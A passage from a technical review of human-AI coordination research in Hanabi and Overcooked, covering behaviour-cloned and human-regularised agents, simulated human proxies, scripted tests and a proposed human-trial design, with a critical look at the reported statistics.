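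Kantack set the weights by trial and error. He took four at a time, tried each one lower, unchanged and higher in all 81 combinations, kept the best, and went on until nothing improved. This produced three versions of Cyclone, which differ in what counted as best:

- The human-like version agrees most often with 376 decisions that Kantack made in his own games. It matched 64.2% of them.
- The self-play version scores highest with a copy of itself.
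- The complementary version, which entered the contest, scores highest with the human-like version as its partner.

The 64.2% is close to the accuracy of the clone trained on 235,000 games, but one player is probably easier to predict than thousands. Kantack also appears to have measured the match on the same decisions he used to choose the weights, so the figure could be lower on new decisions.

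Some of the weights show what training with the clone added. All three versions assign −1 to an early failed play, so their weights are on roughly the same scale.

| Factor | Human-like | Complementary | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner plays a playable card | 1.5 | 10 | 2 |
| Discarding a card that isn't the last of its kind | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Pointing out a single card that is unplayable | 0 | −5 | −4 |
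| Playing a single card that the partner pointed out | 3 | 1.5 | 5 |

The human-like version does not avoid pointing out unplayable cards, so a partner who assumes that a hinted card is playable will sometimes lose a life. The complementary version allows for this by giving less weight to playing hinted cards, and it avoids pointing out unplayable cards itself. The self-play version relies on these hints most, because its copy rarely gives bad ones.

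Copying could not have produced this combination, because the best copy of Kantack gives misleading hints and trusts hints as he does. An agent that trains with the copy can play differently, and it keeps whatever raises the team's score. Kantack thinks the higher discard weight has a similar origin. The agent discards more so that its partner has to discard less, probably because the agent is the better judge of which cards to keep.

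Training also led Cyclone to give up on cards it was unlikely to play in time. Once the deck is down to 29 cards, it will discard a 5 of any colour whose stack is still empty. People usually try to keep their 5s, since losing one rules out a perfect score.

In early tests with only two people, teams of a person and the complementary version outscored both human pairs, which averaged 17, and pairs of complementary agents, which averaged 20.1. Kantack's suggestion that Cyclone may be a better partner than a person rests on those two people. With the contest's 21 people, Cyclone averaged 16.5, about 4 points more than the Off-Belief agent but slightly less than the average of 17 that Kantack gives for human pairs on hanab.live.

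The published figures also disagree. Two games with each of 21 people make 42 games per agent, but the caption to Kantack's results lists at least 49. Johns Hopkins APL's announcement of Cyclone lists 40 games, 500 recorded moves instead of 376, and an accuracy of 70%. APL also reports that Cyclone scored higher than human-only teams, which doesn't fit the 17 points for human pairs unless APL compared Cyclone with weaker pairs. These differences cast little doubt on who won, but it is unclear which games the 16.5 covers.

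One reason 376 decisions by one person were enough to win could be that a clone with 12 weights applies the same priorities in every position, familiar or not. It will get many details wrong, but a partner is unlikely to find an unfamiliar position in which it acts arbitrarily. A large neural network can copy details much better, but its behaviour in unfamiliar positions is harder to predict.

### Keeping an agent close to human play

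Hu and colleagues describe how training an agent with a neural clone can go wrong. The agent may find unusual moves that the clone happens to respond well to, even though the clone has no relevant human examples and a person would respond differently. The agent then learns to rely on those moves. Hu and colleagues add that people may find such an agent senseless and change how they play, or quit. If so, the two explanations that Siu and colleagues give would reinforce each other, because a person who loses trust and changes strategy takes the game even further from the recorded human games.

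Their method, piKL3, makes the agent prefer moves that people make unless another move is clearly better. This is called human-regularised reinforcement learning. If $Q(a)$ is the expected score after move $a$, and $p(a)$ is the probability that the clone gives to that move, the agent chooses the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+\lambda\ln p(a)$$

$\lambda$ sets how strongly human habits count. Suppose the clone gives an ordinary move a probability of 60% and an odd one 2%. The agent then prefers the odd move only if it gains at least $\lambda\ln 30$, about $3.4\lambda$, more points than the ordinary one. With $\lambda=0.1$ that is 0.34 points, and with $\lambda=2$ it is 6.8 points.

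The method has three stages:

1. Improve the clone. A program plays 250,000 games by looking ahead from each position and applying the rule above, with $\lambda$ ranging from about 1 to 10. A new model learns to copy those games. It can imitate players of different strengths, and with copies of itself it averages from 21.8 to 22.7 points, compared with 19.7 for the original clone.
2. Train an agent with the new model as its partner, using a small penalty ($\lambda=0.1$) for moves the original clone finds unlikely.
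3. In real games, simulate thousands of continuations before each move. The agent departs from its trained policy only if another move looks much better ($\lambda=2$), which should catch disastrous moves in unfamiliar positions.

The first human experiment had 56 testers of mixed ability. Each tester played with piKL3, with an agent trained on the plain clone without any penalty, and with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. Partners had random usernames, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't identify them. A lost game counted as zero.

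| Testers' own rating | Number | With a human expert | With the plain clone-trained agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Beginner | 17 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| Everyone | 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 outperforms human experts as a partner for strangers. Its 2.6-point lead is only about 1.4 times the margin of error if the three columns are treated as independent samples. A paired analysis could be more precise because the same testers played with every partner, but the published averages aren't enough to determine whether the lead is real. Expert testers did much better with another expert than with either agent. Experts share well-known conventions, and few of them play on the site that supplied the training data.

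The two agents' scores with the whole group are too close to tell which agent played better. In AI-only play, their scores were also close: the plain agent scored 23.2 with the clone it had trained with, and piKL3's agent, before the extra simulation in stage 3, scored between 23.0 and 23.3 with its own partner model. Both scored about 6 points lower with people. Keeping the agent close to human play did not remove this gap, at least for this group.

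In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games, knowing which was which. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and had perfect scores in 32% of 113 games, compared with 21.2 points and 23% of 111 games with the plain agent. Hu and colleagues call these differences "strongly suggestive", with $p$-values of 0.097 for average scores and 0.058 for perfect scores. But those values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-sided tests would roughly double them. The experiment compared only the complete method with the plain agent, so we can't tell from it which of the three stages helped.

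Agents trained with human data did well here despite the gaps that Siu and colleagues describe. The same researchers acknowledge that piKL3 has some of the best reported results with people. Situations missing from the human games probably lowered these agents' scores, but nobody has measured by how much.

### How much poor state coverage costs

The best measurement of the cost comes from agents that had no human data at all. Section 2 described how Gessler and colleagues narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play by starting training games from varied states. They repeated the collection of states ten times during training, so that it kept up with the agents' changing habits. The agents with and without varied states trained for the same number of steps. In the three kitchens where unfamiliar partners had caused trouble, average scores changed as follows:

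| Kitchen | Ordinary: with a copy | Ordinary: with another run | Varied states: with a copy | Varied states: with another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Summed across the kitchens, the gap between agents' scores with their own copies and their scores with agents from another training run shrank from 283 points to 123. The remedy removed 57% of the gap, although Gessler and colleagues write that it nearly closes the gap in every kitchen. The new agents also scored higher with their own copies in two of the kitchens, so part of their improvement with other partners may just reflect better cooking. The remedy had a clearer benefit in that no pairing failed completely any more.

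They concluded that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination, because an agent can do well in it mostly by being ready for unfamiliar states. So they built OvercookedV2, where agents can see only part of the kitchen and the recipe varies. In many of its kitchens only one cook can see which recipe to make, and has to let the other know. The new kitchens come in three types, each with a simple and a harder version:

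- In Grounded Coordination, the cook who knows the recipe can lose some points to press a button that shows it to the other.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they go along.
- In Demo Cook, one cook can show the recipe only by starting to make it.

The agents lose points for wrong deliveries, which is why many scores are negative. These are averages for ten agents of each kind:

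| Kitchen | Varied states: with a copy | Ordinary: with another run | Varied states: with another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 156 | −55 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 165 | −12 | −16 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 161 | −81 | −55 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 137 | −30 | −12 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 170 | 36 | 112 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 192 | 40 | 60 |

Practice in varied states made a large difference only in the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where putting an ingredient in the pot directly shows what to cook. In the other kitchens, agents had learned private signals, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter, and practice in more states doesn't teach an agent what an unfamiliar partner means by them. Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play agents also scored far lower with agents from other training runs than self-play agents did with copies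 of themselves, though Fictitious Co-Play's scores stayed above zero.

State coverage therefore explains much of the gap in kitchens where both cooks see everything, but little of it in kitchens where one cook has to interpret the other's signals. Hanabi is more like the second kind, because players have to interpret every hint. These experiments used only AI partners, so they don't show that records of human games lack the states an agent will need.

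### Do states that people never reach matter?

One could reply that an agent meant for people has no need to handle situations that people never create. This is correct in one respect. What an agent loses through poor responses is

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\ell(s)$$

where $d(s)$ is how often situation $s$ arises and $\ell(s)$ is what a poor response to it costs. If $d(s)$ is zero, the size of $\ell(s)$ doesn't matter. Preparing for everything can also waste effort. Ross and colleagues point out that early, half-trained clones get into many situations that a better one would never see.

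But $d(s)$ has to describe the team that will actually play, a person and this agent, and records of human-only games describe a different team. Cyclone discards 5s that a person would keep, so its partner faces positions that human pairs seldom produce. Someone who has stopped trusting an agent's hints may hold playable cards for many turns, which is also rare between people who trust each other.

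Positions missing from records of human games can matter even if no person ever reaches them. An agent that practises with a clone trained on those records may try thousands of such positions and learn from the clone's arbitrary responses, which can affect how it plays in ordinary positions. The records may also lack situations that people do reach, because players abandoned the game at that point.

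It holds best for an agent that plays much as people do, with partners who treat it as they would treat a person. Regularisation makes an agent play more like people, but it discourages unusual moves that would help the team, possibly including some like Cyclone's discards. The alternative is to let the agent play differently and train it on a wider range of situations, for example by starting games from varied states or by blocking common ones, as Kang and colleagues do. The most relevant examples would come from games between people and the agent. A developer would have to keep collecting them, because each round of training changes how the agent plays and therefore which situations its partners face.

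## Whether simulated humans can replace human testers

An agent changes with every round of training, and few developers can recruit a new group of people each time. Siu and colleagues (2025) paid participants up to $30 for eight games of Hanabi. At that rate, 1,000 games with a single agent would require 125 people and cost up to $3,750. Short games of Overcooked cost much less. Zhang and colleagues paid 73 people $11 each, or about $800 for 438 games. But the next version of the agent needs another trial, and the new participants may be better or worse players than the last ones. McDonald and Gonzalez note that researchers often rebuild the networking, interface and data collection from scratch for each study.

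A simulated human, or human proxy, can play thousands of games at almost no cost, and every agent can be tested with the same one. It can replace human testers only if an agent's score with the proxy predicts its score with people.

### How the Hanabi challenge builds its proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues built four proxies for their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), two for two-player Hanabi and two for three-player. They used 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all between people who follow the H-Group conventions. The training has two stages:

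1. A network that remembers the game so far learns to predict each human move. After every pass through the data, this clone plays 5,000 games with a copy of itself, and the researchers keep the version with the highest average score.
2. The clone then improves through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from the original.

In the second stage, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

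$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{game}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}\big)$$

$L_{\text{game}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning term, which falls as the proxy's score rises. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the proxy's probabilities for its next move are from the clone's, and is zero when the two are identical. With $\lambda=1$ the proxy would remain a clone, and with $\lambda=0$ the second stage would be ordinary self-play. In tests without the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalty, the resulting players were weak, incompatible with human conventions, or both.

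The clones needed the second stage because they often lost all three lives, especially in three-player games:

| | Two-player, first | Two-player, second | Three-player, first | Three-player, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone: average with copies | 19.6 | 19.0 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| Proxy: average with copies | 22.6 | 23.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Clone: games scoring 0 | 11.4% | 17.7% | 75.8% | 66.0% |
| Proxy: games scoring 0 | 0.10% | 0.04% | 0.34% | 0.20% |

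The researchers keep the proxies on their own server. Entrants register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games, in which their agent sees only what a Hanabi player would see. If the proxies were public, developers could train agents to suit the proxies' quirks, and a high score would no longer be much evidence of how well an agent plays with unfamiliar partners. Only 3,079 of the human games are public (1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player), partly for the same reason and partly to encourage methods that need little human data.

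Access to the private games makes a large difference. An agent trained with a clone of the public two-player games averaged 19.4 points with the proxies, while the same method with a clone of the whole dataset averaged 22.6. In three-player games, the averages were 11.9 and 18.8. Some of that gain may come from better knowledge of how people play, and some from familiarity with proxies that learned from the same games, but we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

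### How well the proxies imitate people

In the first of three checks, Dizdarević and colleagues paired the proxies with the original clones. Most of these games went well, but some failed completely. In three-player games, teams of one proxy and two clones had median scores of 17 or more, although the clones did badly on their own. This suggests that the proxies kept the clones' conventions, but it compares the proxies only with the clones they were developed from.

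Second, they tested the proxies on human games that the clones had not trained on. Both two-player proxies predicted 63% of the moves, 3 and 8 percentage points below their respective clones. The human move was among a proxy's two most likely choices 82% of the time and among its four most likely 95% of the time. These figures are good for a game that often allows several reasonable moves. However, the challenge's results show that a policy can predict human moves well and still be a very poor partner. The clone of the public games predicted unseen moves better than any other entry but averaged only 2.1 points with the two-player proxies. Off-Belief Learning, the agent from section 2 that avoids private conventions, predicted moves less well but averaged 21.0.

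Third, they compared two habits. People gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they had a token available, and the two-player proxies did so on 45% and 48%. People and proxies also knew about the same amount about the cards they played. But these are averages over many thousands of games, and two players can hint equally often but mean quite different things by their hints.

No live person took part in any of these checks. The researchers write that the ultimate validation would require people to play with the proxies and compare that with playing other people, and they leave it to future work.

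### The first results

These are average and median scores with the proxies:

| Agent | Two-player average | Median | Three-player average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.0 | 22 | – | – |
| Trained with a clone of the public games | 19.4 | 20 | 11.9 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 | 16 | 11.6 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 19 | 12.9 | 18 |
| Proxy method, public games only | 12.8 | 15 | 14.0 | 16 |
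| Plain self-play | 10.2 | 14 | 6.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.9 | 0 | 14.6 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 0 | 14.4 | 18 |
| Clone of the public games | 2.1 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |

The best two-player agent used no human data. Other-Play's median score is 5 points above its average, so it probably plays well in most games and loses all three lives in many of the others. A developer could act on this pattern, which would be hard to see in a human trial with a few dozen games per agent.

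Two earlier human experiments allow a rough comparison. In the 2025 experiment by Siu and colleagues, people scored more with the Off-Belief agents than with Other-Play, as the proxies did. But in the Johns Hopkins contest from section 7, an Off-Belief agent averaged only about 12.5 points with 21 people, compared with a score of 21 with the proxies. Those people were laboratory staff, while the proxies represent regulars on a website where everyone has studied the same conventions. The proxy score is therefore at best a forecast for partners like those regulars.

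### Comparing proxy scores with human scores

A proxy doesn't need to give the right score to be useful. Let $e_a$ be the error for agent $a$, meaning its average score with the proxy minus its average with people. For two agents $a$ and $b$,

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(a)-J_{\text{proxy}}(b)=\big[J_{\text{human}}(a)-J_{\text{human}}(b)\big]+(e_a-e_b)$$

If the proxy overstates every agent by 5 points, the errors cancel and the ranking is still correct. The ranking goes wrong when the proxy flatters one agent much more than another. To find out whether it does, researchers have to test several agents with both the proxy and people, as three Overcooked papers from section 3 did:

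| Paper and agents | With a proxy | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, seven methods | State blocking first in all five kitchens | State blocking first in all five kitchens |
| Zhang and colleagues, CECP and its rivals | CECP first on average over five kitchens | CECP first in the two kitchens tested |
| Liang and colleagues, three simulated populations with and without GAMMA | GAMMA equal or better in every kitchen | GAMMA better in all six comparisons, five of them significant |
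| Liang and colleagues, GAMMA-HA and a clone-trained agent | No clear difference in final score | GAMMA-HA ahead by 91 to 54 in one kitchen and 93 to 85 in the other |

In the first two papers, the method that scored best with the proxies also scored best with people. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers seldom test a method with people after it has lost with AI partners (section 3). Both papers show the scores only in charts, and Kang and colleagues rescale theirs, so the sizes of the differences are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues also average their main proxy result over five kitchens but tested people in only two, which alone could make the other methods rank differently with proxies than with people.

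These Overcooked proxies are much cruder than the Hanabi ones. The proxy that Zhang and colleagues used for testing learned from five recorded games in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where it learned from only three. A few pairs of players can't represent everyone who might play the game.

The last row of the table is the case from section 3 where the proxy overrated an agent that had trained with a similar partner. In the equation above, $e_a-e_b$ offset nearly all of GAMMA-HA's lead in Counter Circuit. (In Multi-Strategy Counter the proxy result was arguably right, because GAMMA-HA's 8-point lead with people wasn't significant.) Liang and colleagues had expected this problem and left clone-trained agents out of their main proxy comparison.

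They also paired the two agents with unfamiliar self-play partners trained without human data, and GAMMA-HA did better than the clone-trained agent. In this one comparison, results with self-play partners predicted performance with people better than results with the proxy did. Developers who train agents with human data would do well to test with both kinds of partner.

Human scores are not perfectly repeatable either, and a proxy can't be expected to match people more closely than one group of people matches another. Liang and colleagues include an older set of human results, which they label outdated. Six kinds of agent appear in both sets:

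| Agent | Counter Circuit, older | Counter Circuit, final | Multi-Strategy Counter, older | Multi-Strategy Counter, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 32 | 26 | 44 | 34 |
| FCP with GAMMA | 78 | 58 | 74 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 70 | 57 | 32 | 27 |
| CoMeDi with GAMMA | 78 | 72 | 32 | 35 |
| Clone-trained | 62 | 54 | 98 | 85 |
| Clone-trained with GAMMA | 72 | 60 | 96 | 78 |

Eleven of the twelve scores fell, by between 5 and 20 points. The participants were probably different, and the researchers may have retrained some agents in between. But the agents' ranking hardly changed, with only one neighbouring pair swapping places in each kitchen. A good proxy should therefore rank these agents almost correctly, but we shouldn't expect it to predict a score to within 5 points.

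### What a proxy can learn from human pairs

A proxy trained on games between people can capture some of the reasons that agents do worse with human partners, and has no way of learning others:

| Source of lost points | What the proxy can copy | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions | Those of the recorded players | Those of any other group |
| Mistakes | Common ones | Rare ones, and more of them after reinforcement learning |
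| Differences in skill and pace | The typical player in the records | The full range of players |
| Unfamiliar situations | Responses to situations that human pairs create | Responses to situations that only an AI partner creates |
| Learning over several games | Nothing, if it starts each game afresh | What people remember about a partner |
| Loss of trust | Reactions to another person's bad moves, if the records contain enough of them | Reactions to an AI's bad moves |

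Researchers train proxies to play sensibly, but this training can also remove human errors. The two-player Hanabi proxies lose all three lives in at most one game in a thousand, while the people who played with AI agents in the 2017 experiment from section 5 did so in 57% of their games. These people were less practised than hanab.live regulars and some of their partners were poor, but an agent meant for people like them needs a test partner that sometimes plays the wrong card.

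A single clone trained on many people's play also blends them into one player. Liang and colleagues mapped playing styles and found that the clone covered only part of the range in its own training data. An agent could score well with the clone and still fail with people who play unusually fast or prefer a different route around the kitchen.

For trust, it matters whether the proxy responds to what its partner does. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that their proxies do, since the network remembers the game so far. They write that after an unexpected move, the proxy will take into account that its partner uses a different convention. The proxy can change its play after such a move, but its training included no examples of how a person would do so. Both players in the recorded games followed H-Group conventions, and in the second stage the proxy's partner was a copy of itself.

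The penalty that keeps the proxy close to human play also applies only in positions that come up during that self-play. If a strange partner leads the game into other positions, nothing has kept the proxy close to human play there. It may become more cautious after two bad hints, as a person might, or it may keep following hints. Its 63% accuracy was measured on games between people, so it doesn't show which would happen.

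Training a simulated human on games between people and AI agents would help, but it would learn only how people react to the agents in those games, and the agent that needs testing is usually new.

### Language models as partners

A language model is trained on a lot of text about how people behave, so a developer could ask one to play as an impatient beginner or as someone who distrusts machines. The model could also give a trust rating after each move. In Sheng and Paleja's tests (section 3), the same agent did best both with language models and with people, which is encouraging, though that agent was the researchers' own.

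DeepSeek-R1's results in the Hanabi challenge are less encouraging. Dizdarević and colleagues tested it as an agent, not as a simulated person, but its scores also show whether it could stand in for a hanab.live player. The two-player proxies average 22.8 with one another. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.4 with them, and 9.9 when its instructions described the H-Group conventions. In both cases it scored 0 in at least half of its games. Describing the conventions helped, but didn't make the model play like someone who uses them.

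In three-player games, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score of any agent tested, and the description of the conventions made almost no difference. It led the next agent by only 0.6 points and played 100 games while the other agents played 1,000, so the lead may be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 is a model from early 2025 with no training in Hanabi, and newer models may do much better.

A model that plays better would not necessarily simulate people better. A model told to act distrustful will do so, but it may lose trust after one bad move when people would take three, or regain it too quickly. A developer can't correct these errors without records of how real people responded.

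### Scripted tests

A developer can test how an agent handles one particular situation instead of simulating a whole person. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), Knott, Carroll and colleagues adapt this idea from software engineering, where programmers write small "unit tests" for separate parts of a program. They suggest that designers look for unusual states and partner behaviour, then check that the agent responds reasonably. Their tests for Overcooked revealed effects of different training methods that were mostly not visible in average scores.

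The scripted cook that Biswas and colleagues used (section 5) is close to such a test. Other results in earlier sections suggest further ones:

| Scripted situation | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Several counters already have plates on them | The agent keeps making soup |
| The partner stands in a narrow passage for 20 timesteps | The agent takes another route or does another job |
| The partner leaves a playable Hanabi card in hand after a hint | The agent gives clearer information when it can afford to |
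| The partner plays a card after a hint and loses a life | The agent avoids giving the same kind of misleading hint again |

Zhang and colleagues offer a way to test adaptation without writing each situation by hand. They recorded 8,000 games with partners from each of three stages of training. They then selected states that CECP had reached more than ten times with partners from every stage and compared its choices in the same state across stages. In all five standard kitchens, its choices depended on the partner's training stage more than chance would explain. An agent that ignores its partner's skill would fail this test even if its average score was good.

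A scripted test can include situations that never occur in human records, and it shows exactly where an agent went wrong. But the designer has to think of each situation and decide what counts as a reasonable response. The results also don't predict how well the agent will do with people. An agent that fails one test in twenty may lose almost nothing with human partners if the situation it fails is rare, or most of its games if that situation comes up in every one.

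### A test plan

The following plan for two-player Hanabi uses tests without human players to screen agents and a human trial to check how reliable those tests are.

1. **Choose 16 agents.** They should come from many different methods, with no more than two or three versions of any one. A few should have poor AI-only scores, because a trial that includes only the best agents can't show whether a low score is a reliable warning.
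2. **Run the AI-only tests.** Play at least 1,000 games per agent in self-play and the same number in each kind of cross-play. Then run the scripted tests.
3. **Test with proxies.** Use at least two, one based on experts and one on casual players, and keep their training games separate from any human data the agents have learned from. Before recruiting anyone, publish the ranking that each score predicts.
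4. **Recruit 160 people.** Each plays ten games with each of two agents, in separate sessions. Chance decides which two agents a person gets and in which order, and neutral names hide which is which. Beginners and experienced players should be spread evenly over the agents.
5. **Control the luck of the deal.** Every agent gets the same 200 shuffles of the deck, but no participant sees the same shuffle twice.
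6. **Measure trust during play.** Half of the participants make the small bets described in section 6, and the other half play without them.
7. **Offer a choice.** At the end, each person picks one of the two agents for an extra game.
8. **Add human pairs.** Some further participants play with another person under the same conditions, to show how many points strangers lose with each other.

Each agent would play 200 games with 20 people. At the rate Siu and colleagues paid, 20 games would cost up to $75 per person, or $12,000 for the 160 people who play with agents.

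The number 16 comes from a rough calculation. Suppose the agents' true averages with people have a standard deviation of 2 points, different people's averages with the same agent have one of 3, and luck in a single game adds one of 5 (all guesses). The margin of error for an agent's measured average, as a standard error, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{20}+\frac{5^2}{200}}\approx0.76$$

With that much noise, a true correlation of 0.7 between a proxy's scores and human scores would show up as about 0.65, and a trial with 16 agents would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with the same probability would take about 34 agents. Showing that a proxy predicts human scores better than cross-play does would usually take even more agents, because the proxy and cross-play scores are likely to be correlated with each other.

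The analysis should count each agent as one data point, however many people played with it. The trend over the ten games matters as well as the average, because an agent that starts badly may be the better partner by the end. The software should also record what each player does. Kang and colleagues counted players' actions in Overcooked and found that their agent took 2.2 passed items per game, compared with 0.6 for a self-play agent.

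An Overcooked version of the trial needs extra care with internet delays. If the game runs on a distant server, every move travels there and back, and a partner that seems to hesitate or get in the way may only have a slow connection. McDonald and Gonzalez's software avoids this by running the game in each participant's browser. It can also use the same game code for training and for the human trial, which removes another difference between training and the trial.

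The 3,200 recorded games would then be the right data for training a better proxy. The developer could train it on the games with 12 of the agents, then use it to predict the scores the other four earned with human partners. Repeating this with different groups of four would show whether a proxy trained on games between people and AI agents can predict how well people will do with a new agent.
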